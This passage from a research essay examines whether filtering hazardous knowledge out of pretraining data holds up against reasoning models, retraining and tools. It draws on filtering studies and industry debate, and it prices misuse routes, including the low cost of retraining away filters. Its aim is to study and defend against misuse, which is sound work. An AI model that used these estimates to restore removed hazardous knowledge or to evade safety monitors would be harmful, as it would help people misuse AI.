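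The researchers stopped the filtered models from using the abstracts by adding circuit breaking, an unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes the unwanted subject. The models then failed the open-book questions even though the text they were given contained the answers. Circuit breaking might stop a model from deriving filtered knowledge for the same reason, but further training can easily undo it. O'Brien and colleagues call for methods that stop a model from reasoning about unwanted knowledge and are harder to remove.

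They also think the open-book result is useful to companies that control access to their models. Such a company could filter a subject with legitimate uses out of its training data, then give trusted users a version of the model connected to a database on that subject. Other users would get the model without the database. This arrangement would protect much less if a reasoning model could work out the database's contents by itself.

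### Why these tests say little about derivation

None of the *Deep Ignorance* models wrote a reasoning trace. In the multiple-choice tests they chose an option immediately, and in the completion tests O'Brien and colleagues only measured probabilities. The researchers did not give the models formal instruction training because they planned to ask only single questions.

The filtered model's low score doesn't come from unfamiliarity with the question format, though. The models had already seen many questions, since about 17% of the tokens in the last part of training came from Flan, a large collection of instructions and answers. The researchers also trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on nearly 99,000 more multiple-choice documents. Both improved by about 2 points on the 868 questions, and the gap between them stayed the same.

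The results show that the filtered models couldn't recall the missing facts. They also provide some evidence about whether the models inferred those facts during training, as the model that identified "City 50337" from scattered distances did. If the filtered models had pieced together many of the missing facts from hints in the remaining text, they should have scored above chance on the completion questions, but at this size and with this much text, they apparently didn't.

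But a model that answers immediately can't work through a derivation first. Suppose a filtered model has learned the altitude of La Paz and the Clausius–Clapeyron relation. Deriving the boiling point of water there takes five steps, which the model can't write out if researchers measure the probability it assigns to "88 °C" straight after the question. It could score at chance on such questions but get most of them right with a few hundred tokens of reasoning.

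### Anthropic's paired models

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic trained pairs of models from scratch, one on unfiltered data and the other on data filtered to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They drew the filtered training data from a larger pool so that both models in a pair saw the same number of documents.

The filtered model's accuracy on WMDP questions was 30.8%, compared with 33.7% for its twin. Chance is 25%, so the filter removed a third of the unfiltered model's lead:

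(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.33

This is the 33% reduction that Anthropic reported. The filtered model kept the other two-thirds, which could come from documents the filter missed, general science or clues in the answer options. Chen and colleagues used ordinary multiple-choice questions and don't report removing questions that are easy to guess. The drop is much smaller than in *Deep Ignorance*, but the unfiltered model started much closer to chance, so the two filters are hard to compare.

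The filtered models showed no significant loss in general knowledge, school and college chemistry and biology, programming or ordinary prose. Results in mathematics varied too much between filter settings to show a clear effect.

Their tests of classifiers also show how difficult it is to judge a filter before training a model on its output. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model, was slightly better than a small specialised classifier at labelling artificial documents the researchers had generated. But when they used Claude to recheck the documents that the small classifier flagged, the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on the WMDP questions than one trained with no filter. The researchers think real web pages may have differed too much from the artificial documents.

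The models answered after seeing a few solved examples. The published results include no tests in which the models wrote out their reasoning, had a larger reasoning budget or were trained to reason. Like *Deep Ignorance*, the experiment measures what a filtered model can produce without reasoning first.

### gpt-oss, a filtered model that reasons

Of the released models, gpt-oss comes closest to the case in question. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two open models with about 117 billion and 21 billion weights. OpenAI removed harmful content from their pretraining data, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", by reusing filters it had built for GPT-4o. It then used reinforcement learning to train both models to reason, with methods similar to those it used for o3.

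Users can set the reasoning effort to low, medium or high. These are the results for the larger model without tools:

| Test | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (school mathematics competition) | 50.4% | 80.0% | 92.5% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 67.1% | 73.1% | 80.1% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.9% | 88.0% | 90.0% |

More reasoning helped most in mathematics, where the answer follows from the question, and least on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. This fits the distinction between facts that can be worked out and arbitrary ones, although MMLU also had less room for improvement. None of these tests focuses on the filtered subject, so they show only that a filtered model can become good at reasoning.

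Anyone can download gpt-oss and test whether its answers about a filtered subject improve across its three effort levels, but the result would be hard to interpret. If it got more questions right at high effort, it might have derived the answers or recalled facts that the filter missed. It could also have learned some of the answers during reinforcement learning, since OpenAI's training problems covered science as well as mathematics and programming.

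A version of gpt-oss trained without the filter would help separate these possibilities. If it immediately answered a question that gpt-oss failed, the filter probably removed the fact, and testers could then check whether gpt-oss recovered it by reasoning. Without this comparison, a failure might only mean that the question was too hard for any model of this size, and testers can't tell how much the filter changed.

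Outsiders also can't check the filter. O'Brien and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that companies that mentioned filtering their pretraining data had not said precisely what they removed, how, how much, or how they judged whether the filtering worked.

The closest thing to a comparison is in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), which found that gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, an OpenAI model trained on roughly twice as much biology text. But o4-mini is not a copy of gpt-oss with the missing text restored, so other differences in training could have hidden an effect. Halving the text on a subject is also much milder than filtering it out, because a model trained on 500 mentions of a fact instead of 1,000 will probably still learn it.

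### Filtered models from 2026

A limited search of research papers from 2026 found no case where researchers gave a filtered model reasoning training and then compared it with a matching unfiltered model on the filtered subject. Such a test may exist, because the search didn't cover AI companies' own documents on their models or recent work by research groups such as EleutherAI, Geodesic Research and the UK AI Security Institute.

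*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the nearest case found, a model whose developers combined pretraining filters with large-scale reinforcement learning. The filters they describe removed personal data and not-safe-for-work content, and they plan to add filters for particular kinds of harm later. Removing personal data may prevent a model from repeating someone's address, but an address is an arbitrary fact that reasoning could not recover. The case therefore provides no evidence about whether a model can work out filtered scientific facts that follow from other science.

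### The missing experiment

A direct test would start with a harmless subject, so that researchers could publish the questions, the reasoning traces and the filtered documents. High-altitude cooking would work well because it includes all three kinds of missing fact. A town's altitude and general physics determine the boiling point of water there. They constrain but don't determine the cooking time for a local potato, and the name of a dish is arbitrary.

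The researchers would train two models on the same text, except that for one model they would replace everything on high-altitude cooking with unrelated documents of similar quality. Training several pairs would be better, because two models can differ by chance even when they learn from identical text. A group with enough money might also remove only some of the documents for one model, leaving a known number of mentions of certain dishes. That would show how much reasoning helps a model recall facts that a filter has nearly eliminated.

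Both twins would then get the same reasoning training on mathematics, programming and general science. The training questions must not mention high-altitude cooking, and neither should any worked solutions that another model wrote, because that model would have been trained on the filtered facts and could include them.

Before testing any derivation, the researchers would check that both models still know the premises. The filtered model should give the altitude of La Paz and explain how pressure affects boiling. If it can't, failing to derive the boiling point would show that the filter had removed too much, and would not be evidence about the model's ability to reason.

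The main test would be closed-book, with no search tool and no answer choices. The researchers would sort the questions before seeing any results, by the kind of fact and by the number of steps in the shortest derivation they could find. About 400 questions of each kind would measure a model's accuracy to within 5 percentage points. Every question would come with several reasoning budgets:

- an immediate answer
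- an immediate answer after a long stretch of meaningless text
- a reasoning trace of up to 1,000 tokens
- a trace of up to 30,000 tokens
- many long traces, with a vote on the answer

The meaningless text is there to detect answers that don't depend on the content of the reasoning.

The results would have to allow for lucky guesses, even without answer choices. Someone who answered "90 °C" for every mountain town would sometimes be close enough to count as right. If g is the score of the best simple guess, the share of knowledge that the filtered model has at each budget is

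(filtered score − g) / (unfiltered score − g)

For example, suppose guessing gets 10% of the boiling points right. The unfiltered model gets 80% right when it answers immediately and 90% with long traces, while the filtered model gets 12% and 82%. Measured above guessing, the filtered model's score would rise from 3% to 90% of the unfiltered model's, so reasoning would have undone nearly all of the filter's effect on these facts.

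Now suppose the questions ask for the names of dishes, which are almost impossible to guess. If reasoning raises the unfiltered model's score from 50% to 60% and the filtered model stays at 1%, the filter is still working for arbitrary facts. But if the filtered model rises to 15%, the researchers should suspect that the filter missed some names, because the model can't derive them. Some of its correct boiling points may then also come from data the filter missed.

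Even with that check, the researchers would still need to search the pretraining text and the reasoning questions for the answers. They would also change some premises, for instance by asking about a town at an altitude where no town exists. A model that works out boiling points should answer these questions about as well as the unchanged ones.

Another set of questions would include the premises in the prompt. If the filtered model can work out the boiling point when given the air pressure, but not when it has to recall the pressure, then it has trouble finding the right premises, which a user could supply.

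Researchers should count "I don't know" separately from wrong answers. Rathi and Radford found that models trained on filtered data can still distinguish the removed subject from others, so a filtered model may learn to decline questions it could have worked out. Asking each question again and requiring a best guess would show how often this happens.

The computation needed to train the twins depends mainly on how capable they need to be. Training one *Deep Ignorance* model took about 15,600 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, or five days on 128 chips. OpenAI reports 2.1 million chip-hours for gpt-oss-120b and slightly more than a tenth of that for gpt-oss-20b. A pair of models like gpt-oss-20b would therefore need more than 400,000 chip-hours, which few groups outside the large companies could afford.

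Researchers could start more cheaply by giving reasoning training to the *Deep Ignorance* models, which O'Brien and colleagues have released. The set includes an "extra-weak" version, whose filter removed only 0.94% of the pretraining documents, so researchers could compare several filter strengths. They would first have to sort the biology questions by whether the answers follow from general science.

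If reasoning helped the filtered models on the determined questions but not on the arbitrary ones, that would be good evidence of derivation, even in small models. A failure would be much less informative, because the models might be too weak to derive the answers. They trained on 550 billion tokens, while gpt-oss trained on trillions, and reinforcement learning has few correct answers to reinforce when a model rarely solves hard problems. If the unfiltered twin also failed on general science problems with the same number of steps, the models would be too weak for the test, and the researchers would need a larger pair.

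## Raising the cost of hazardous derivation as an aim of filtering

Researchers have not yet measured how much of a filtered subject a reasoning model can work out. Filtering could be worthwhile even if a model can work out most of it, because filtering can aim to make knowledge harder to reach rather than unreachable. It would still prevent some misuse if deriving the knowledge took more resources than the people likely to misuse it have.

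A forum post, *On excluding dangerous information from training*, argues for a modest aim of this kind. It proposes leaving information about cybersecurity and biological risks out of leading models' training data, to reduce the risks from models in the near and medium term. It doesn't claim that this would eliminate those risks or do much about superintelligence.

### The expected cost of a right answer

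Suppose each attempt to derive a fact costs a for computation and v for checking the result, and has a probability p of being right. If the attempts are independent and the check never errs, a person needs 1/p attempts on average, so the expected cost is

(a + v) / p

A filter works mainly by lowering p.

As an invented example, a novice wants a sponge cake recipe that works in La Paz. Each attempt uses a trace of 30,000 tokens, which costs $0.30 at $10 per million tokens. (That is the price of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*.) The novice can only check a recipe by baking it, which costs $20 in ingredients and time. If an unfiltered model gets the recipe right 80% of the time and a filtered one 10% of the time, the expected costs are

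unfiltered: (0.30 + 20) / 0.8 ≈ $25

filtered: (0.30 + 20) / 0.1 = $203

Nearly all of the $203 pays for test cakes. Free computation would save the novice only $3.

An experienced baker can put some of the missing facts in the prompt, which raises the filtered model's success rate to, say, 25%. She can also spend $2 worth of her time reading each recipe, which lets her reject four out of five wrong ones without baking them. She then bakes only 40% of the recipes, so an attempt costs 0.30 + 2 + 0.4 × 20 = $10.30, and her expected cost is about $41. With the unfiltered model it would be about $24.

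The filter therefore multiplies the novice's cost by eight and the expert's by less than two. The exact numbers are arbitrary, but filtering probably raises a novice's cost by a larger factor than an expert's in general, because an expert's own knowledge can replace some of what the filter removed. Somebody with a hazardous aim also risks discovery when running physical tests, which makes v even larger.

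The formula can badly underestimate the number of attempts needed if some facts are much harder to derive than others. Suppose a model succeeds 40% of the time on half of the missing facts and 1% of the time on the rest. Its average success rate is about 20%, which suggests five attempts per fact. But the easy facts take 2.5 attempts on average and the hard ones take 100, so the overall average is about 51. If the model makes the same false assumption every time, more attempts won't help.

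### The cheapest route

Derivation is only one way to get the recipe, and a person will take the cheapest available route. A filter protects people only if it raises the cost of that route. The table adds two more routes to the example, again with invented costs. Retraining costs $150, including the search for suitable cookbooks, and the retrained model does as well as the unfiltered one.

| Route | Novice | Expert |
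|---|---|---|
| Ask an unfiltered model | $25 | $24 |
| Derive the recipe with the filtered model | $203 | $41 |
| Retrain the filtered model, then ask it | $175 | $174 |
| Experiment without a model | $1,000 | $200 |

If no unfiltered model is available, the novice's cheapest route is retraining, at $175, so a novice with $100 gives up. The expert's cheapest route is derivation, at $41, so $100 is more than enough.

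If another company offers an unfiltered model of similar ability, both costs return to about $25 and the filter no longer protects anyone. How long one developer's filter stays useful therefore depends on what others release, especially as open weights, which anyone can download and run. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber exploits* reports a UK AI Security Institute estimate that open models are four to seven months behind the leading ones. The institute warns of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" from open models' growing ability in cybersecurity. Developers can't recall weights that people have copied, so each unfiltered release can lower the minimum cost, and later filtering does little to raise it.

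Once one person has derived an answer, tested it and posted the result, everyone else only has to search for it.

Anyone who has the cookbooks could read them instead of spending $150 on retraining, so retraining can look cheaper than it is. Retraining makes more sense when there are too many texts for a person to read, or when they are too technical for that person to apply without a model's help.

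### What it costs to train the knowledge back in

The largest of several measured figures related to retraining comes from Rathi and Radford. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge, and measured each model's loss on medical text, which is lower when the model predicts the text better. Their largest model trained with token filtering used 7,000 times as much computation as an unfiltered model with about the same loss. For document filtering, the ratio was about 30. Both ratios grew with model size, so filtering held back larger models more.

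The figure of 7,000 is probably imprecise, because the largest model used only about 100 times as much computation as the smallest. A match at one seven-thousandth of the computation seems to require extending the trend well below the smallest model. The models' answers show the effect more concretely. On common medical questions, the models trained with token filtering gave a tenth as many correct answers as the unfiltered model, and on two sets of medical exam questions they scored around chance.

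Somebody who wants the medical knowledge back can retrain the finished model instead of repeating pretraining, so this ratio does not measure the effort needed to undo the filter. Glarou and Jaggi measured in *DETER* how much medical text that retraining takes.

DETER is their method for making this kind of retraining harder. A filter first removes the most strongly medical documents, which make up 20% of the training text. After every 50 steps of ordinary pretraining, the developer takes one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents, to make the model worse at predicting them. The researchers later trained each finished model on PubMed, a collection of medical research papers, until it predicted those papers as well as an unfiltered model did. The table shows how much text this took, in millions of tokens.

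| Protection | 113 million weights | 521 million | 1.03 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Token filtering | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| DETER | 0.39 | 1.58 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, DETER needed about 20 times as much text as document filtering alone (2.09 million tokens versus 0.10 million), and its advantage grew with model size. It also preserved the model's knowledge of biology better than token filtering did. But 2.09 million tokens is only about 20 novels' worth of text, and training a model of this size on it takes a few cents' worth of computation. The person doing the training would need time and skill worth far more than that, and a model capable enough to be dangerous would be much larger.

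Matching the unfiltered model's loss on research papers is also easier than recovering its medical knowledge, since some of the improvement may come from relearning how such papers are written. Glarou and Jaggi continued training their two largest models well past the point where they matched that loss. DETER still reduced performance on medical questions more than document filtering did, but no longer more than token filtering did.

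Filtering has looked much more durable when measured by answers to questions. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models, with 6.9 billion weights, resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens. That is about 3,000 times as much text as document filtering withstood in the DETER experiments. The two studies also used different models and filters, but much of the gap probably comes from what each counted as recovery.

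Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that training on those 300 million tokens takes about 10 hours on an Nvidia H200 chip and costs $50. They conclude that anyone with suitable data could reverse the filter for less than $100. However, according to a summary of the original experiment in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* (O'Brien, 2026), the retrained models were still well below the unfiltered one, which suggests that the $50 run only partly reversed the filter.

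Maiwald and colleagues trained models with 8 million to 3 billion weights on protein sequences instead of ordinary text, both with and without proteins from viruses. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral sequences and left their performance on other proteins almost unchanged. When the researchers then trained the filtered models on the withheld sequences, they caught up with the unfiltered ones. For the largest model, this extra training took 12 to 20 hours on an H100 chip, which would cost $47 to $79 at the assumed price of $4 an hour. By the usual estimate of training computation, it used less than half a percent of the computation needed for pretraining.

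Results differ on how the effort needed to recover filtered knowledge changes with model size. In the protein models, recovery took a larger share of the pretraining budget as the models grew, contrary to what Rathi and Radford found for language models. In the DETER experiments, the amount of text needed to undo document filtering fell slightly from the smallest model to the largest. An estimate for a model with a trillion weights would therefore depend on which trend is extrapolated.

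### Why none of this measures derivation

In all the retraining experiments, the researchers gave the model the missing texts. A person who relies on the model to derive the missing knowledge doesn't have those texts or doesn't use them. How much effort this takes depends on how often the model derives the right answer and how hard that answer is to check.

Filtered knowledge can be easier to derive than to restore by retraining, or harder. A filtered model that knows the altitude of La Paz can derive the boiling point of water there for a few cents, even if DETER has made it very resistant to retraining on cookbooks. A little retraining on an astronomy book would restore Andromeda's number in Messier's catalogue, but a model can't work that number out by reasoning.

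Rathi and Radford's ratio compares how well models predict medical text, which depends on vocabulary and style as well as facts, so it doesn't measure derivation either. A model could predict the text badly and still answer a medical question correctly after working through the biology. With 1.8 billion weights, their models were probably too small to do much of that reasoning. Models also had no chance to reason first in the loss measurements or in the other two studies.

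The protein study contains some evidence about inference from related material. As the unfiltered models grew from 8 million to 3 billion weights, they became better at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins. Models that had never trained on viral proteins improved 36% as much (95% interval 13% to 60%), so some of what they learned from other proteins carried over. This is closer to the inference that happens during training than to a reasoning model's derivation, but it shows that a larger model can learn more from the data a filter leaves.

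To measure the cost of derivation, researchers could use the filtered and unfiltered twins described in the previous section and record the expense of each correct, checked answer, including failed attempts and the time people spend on checking. The ratio between the twins' costs would show how much the filter raises the cost, and testing novices and experts separately would show whether the increase differs between them.

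### The dispute over whether filtering is worth it

Companies have to decide about filtering without this measurement. Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards against misuse at Anthropic, explained in a post on X why the company decided against relying on filtering for chemical and biological weapons.

Wei saw the appeal of a model that couldn't reveal dangerous knowledge even if someone stole its weights. But when Anthropic filtered out only the most specific information, the model's abilities changed relatively little. Broader filtering had mixed results, and Wei thought that making it work would probably mean removing so much biology and chemistry that the model would be much less useful to scientists.

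Wei expected the problem to get worse as models increasingly use tools to do their own research instead of relying on what they have learned. Anthropic had also tried filtering the data that teaches this kind of research, but that "wasn't enough assurance against misuse". The company preferred to monitor users' requests and the model's replies with classifiers, which it can update when somebody finds a way around them. Wei left open the possibility that filtering might suit other threats better.

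His first point fits Anthropic's published results. In the company's 2025 experiment, filtering reduced above-chance accuracy on questions about hazardous subjects by only a third.

In the cost model, a search tool lets a reasoning model look up a missing fact instead of deriving it. This takes less work and succeeds more often, and the answer is easier to check because the model can cite a source. Filtered models use facts in their prompts almost as well as unfiltered ones do. An extension of Wei's argument is that a company needs some way to stop users from searching for hazardous knowledge through the model, and a monitor good enough for that should also stop them from asking for it directly, so the filter would add nothing.

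This goes too far if monitors sometimes fail, and Rathi and Radford point to easy ways around them. When that happens, an unfiltered model can answer from memory, while a filtered one has to run searches, which gives the monitor more chances to notice. Filtering doesn't have to be sufficient alone to help as an additional layer, but it still has to justify the loss to science, and Wei judged that it didn't.

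*Deep Ignorance*'s lead author, Kyle O'Brien, replied that an account like Wei's was useful but that people needed more evidence before changing their minds. He asked how much related knowledge the filtered models had lost and whether Anthropic had used a simple keyword list or a multi-stage filter. He also asked whether it had replaced the removed documents with harmless biology text, which had prevented most of the collateral damage in his own work. He could not tell whether the tests used textbook questions or realistic tasks, or whether Anthropic had run all of these experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones.

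Outsiders can't answer these questions unless companies publish more. In Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), Stella Biderman of EleutherAI said of large AI companies and filtering, "They could absolutely do this, and who knows if they do it."

O'Brien also argued that the answer depends on how a company releases its model. Anthropic runs its models on its own computers, so it can monitor every request. People who download open weights can remove the monitor and train away the refusals. The developer then has few other safeguards, so even imperfect filtering of the training data is more valuable.

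O'Brien has since become more cautious about that argument. In the autumn of 2026, he wrote that filtering alone is not enough for open models, because people can retrain them or put the missing information in the prompt. He was "somewhat worried" that his 2025 paper had made filtering look too good. He now thinks that aggressive filtering "may work for a time" but won't keep working as models improve, and that developers need methods that stop a model from learning hazardous knowledge later or reasoning about it when a user provides it.

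He also withdrew an argument from the paper. In 2025 he had reasoned that if people could give a model a search tool, the model would add little, since they could search for themselves. He already knew how to program, but by late 2026 he was getting "tremendous uplift" from AI agents that automated his experiments, which showed that a model that can carry out the work is valuable even to someone who has the facts.

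By late 2026, Wei and O'Brien agreed that tools and supplied documents weaken filtering, but they still disagreed about its value. Wei thought it reduced models' usefulness too much for the assurance it gave. O'Brien thought it could gain time, but worried that companies would mistake it for a robust solution.

### Different models for different users

Wei objects partly because a filter takes knowledge from scientists as well as from people who would misuse it. O'Brien's answer is tiered access. The developer would pretrain one model on filtered data and then make two versions. More than 99% of users would get the filtered version, while biologists and other specialists could register for a version trained further on the withheld text.

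Retraining can cheaply restore filtered knowledge to an open model, which weakens the filter, but it would also help a developer that wants a public version without the hazardous knowledge and a second version with it. Judging by the protein results, a developer that already has the withheld data could make the second version for a tiny fraction of the original training cost. Maiwald and colleagues describe another way to get both versions, in which the developer confines the hazardous knowledge to a small part of the network during training and can then remove that part from the public version.

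Companies already restrict whole models in a similar way. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Anthropic has kept Mythos Preview out of general release and offers it to selected organisations for defensive security work. This protects the public by withholding all of the model's abilities, while a filtered public version would withhold only some.

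Tiers don't by themselves help against derivation, because users of the public version can still reason from the science it retains. But if specialists have their own version, the developer can filter the public one more strictly, removing more of the general biology that a derivation would need. This would make the public version less useful to students and hobbyists.

### A filtered model that anyone can download

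Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in autumn 2026, is a reasoning model with open weights. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* reports that the company removed cybersecurity data from both its training text and its reinforcement learning, but kept general programming data. On Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. Nobody has independently verified the results.

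This is closer to the missing experiment than the research on smaller models is, because both versions are highly capable. The filtered one's score of above 80% shows that it can still do much of the work. But Moonshot removed practice as well as documents, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two. The filtered model may have derived what it needed from general programming knowledge, or it may have recalled material that the filter missed. It could presumably also try things and see the results, which a model deriving a fact from memory can't do.

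If every problem had the same chance of success, the measures would have raised the expected number of attempts from 1.10 to 1.23, or by about 12%. The effect could be larger on some problems, since the share left unsolved doubled from 9.5% to 19%. The number of attempts needed may have risen enormously for problems that only the unfiltered version can solve, so the protection depends on whether those are the problems that matter.

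Moonshot says it aims to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". By the cost model, the frontier is the wrong comparison for people who can't use the leading models, because an open model slightly behind a restricted one can still be by far their easiest route. Colville, in *Closing in on Mythos 5*, notes that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came within a few points of Anthropic's Mythos 5 on an important cybersecurity benchmark. Kimi K3.1 Pro also outperformed Moonshot's previous model, so in cybersecurity the general progress outweighed the effect of the filter.

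Other Chinese developers have taken similar steps, which matters because filtering one model achieves little while equally good unfiltered models are available. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the cyber abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it, and that Alibaba released its latest Qwen model without the weights. China's government had proposed banning exports of AI tools for certain kinds of attack.

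### Cheaper computation and better reasoning

Kimi K3.1 Pro costs a third less per token than its predecessor, K3. One company's price cut is weak evidence of a general trend, and a lower price per token doesn't always mean a lower price per answer. If a model is a third cheaper per token but writes traces twice as long, each answer costs a third more. Trace lengths can differ by that much between models, as GLM-5.3's did on the Chinese logic problems.

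For the novice in La Paz, a further price cut of a third would reduce the expected cost only from $203 to $202. When a program can check the answer for almost nothing, v is close to zero, and the same cut lowers the expected cost from $3 to $2 at the 10% success rate. Cheap computation therefore threatens a filter more in programming than in baking or laboratory biology, unless automated laboratories make physical tests much cheaper.

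Better reasoning can have a far larger effect, especially on long derivations. If a derivation takes 500 steps and the model gets 1% of steps wrong, it finishes without an error 0.7% of the time, and the novice pays about $3,100 for a working recipe. Cutting the error rate tenfold, to 0.1%, raises the success rate to 61% and makes the recipe more than 90 times cheaper, at about $33.

A model that knows when it is likely to be wrong would also save the novice money, even with no more right answers. Suppose the filtered model still gives a correct recipe in 10% of attempts but now abstains in 80% of them. The novice bakes only the remaining 20%, half of which work:

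(0.30 + 0.2 × 20) / 0.1 = $43

That is close to the expert's $41. The expert's advantage came largely from rejecting bad recipes before baking them, and a model that abstains at the right times spares the novice some of those recipes. Training a model to report its uncertainty more accurately might therefore make filtering less effective against the people it was most likely to stop.

Cheap checking lowers the cost of finding an arbitrary fact, such as Andromeda's number in the Messier catalogue, but better reasoning doesn't. If each guess costs a cent to check, a person can try all 110 numbers for $1.10 without a model.
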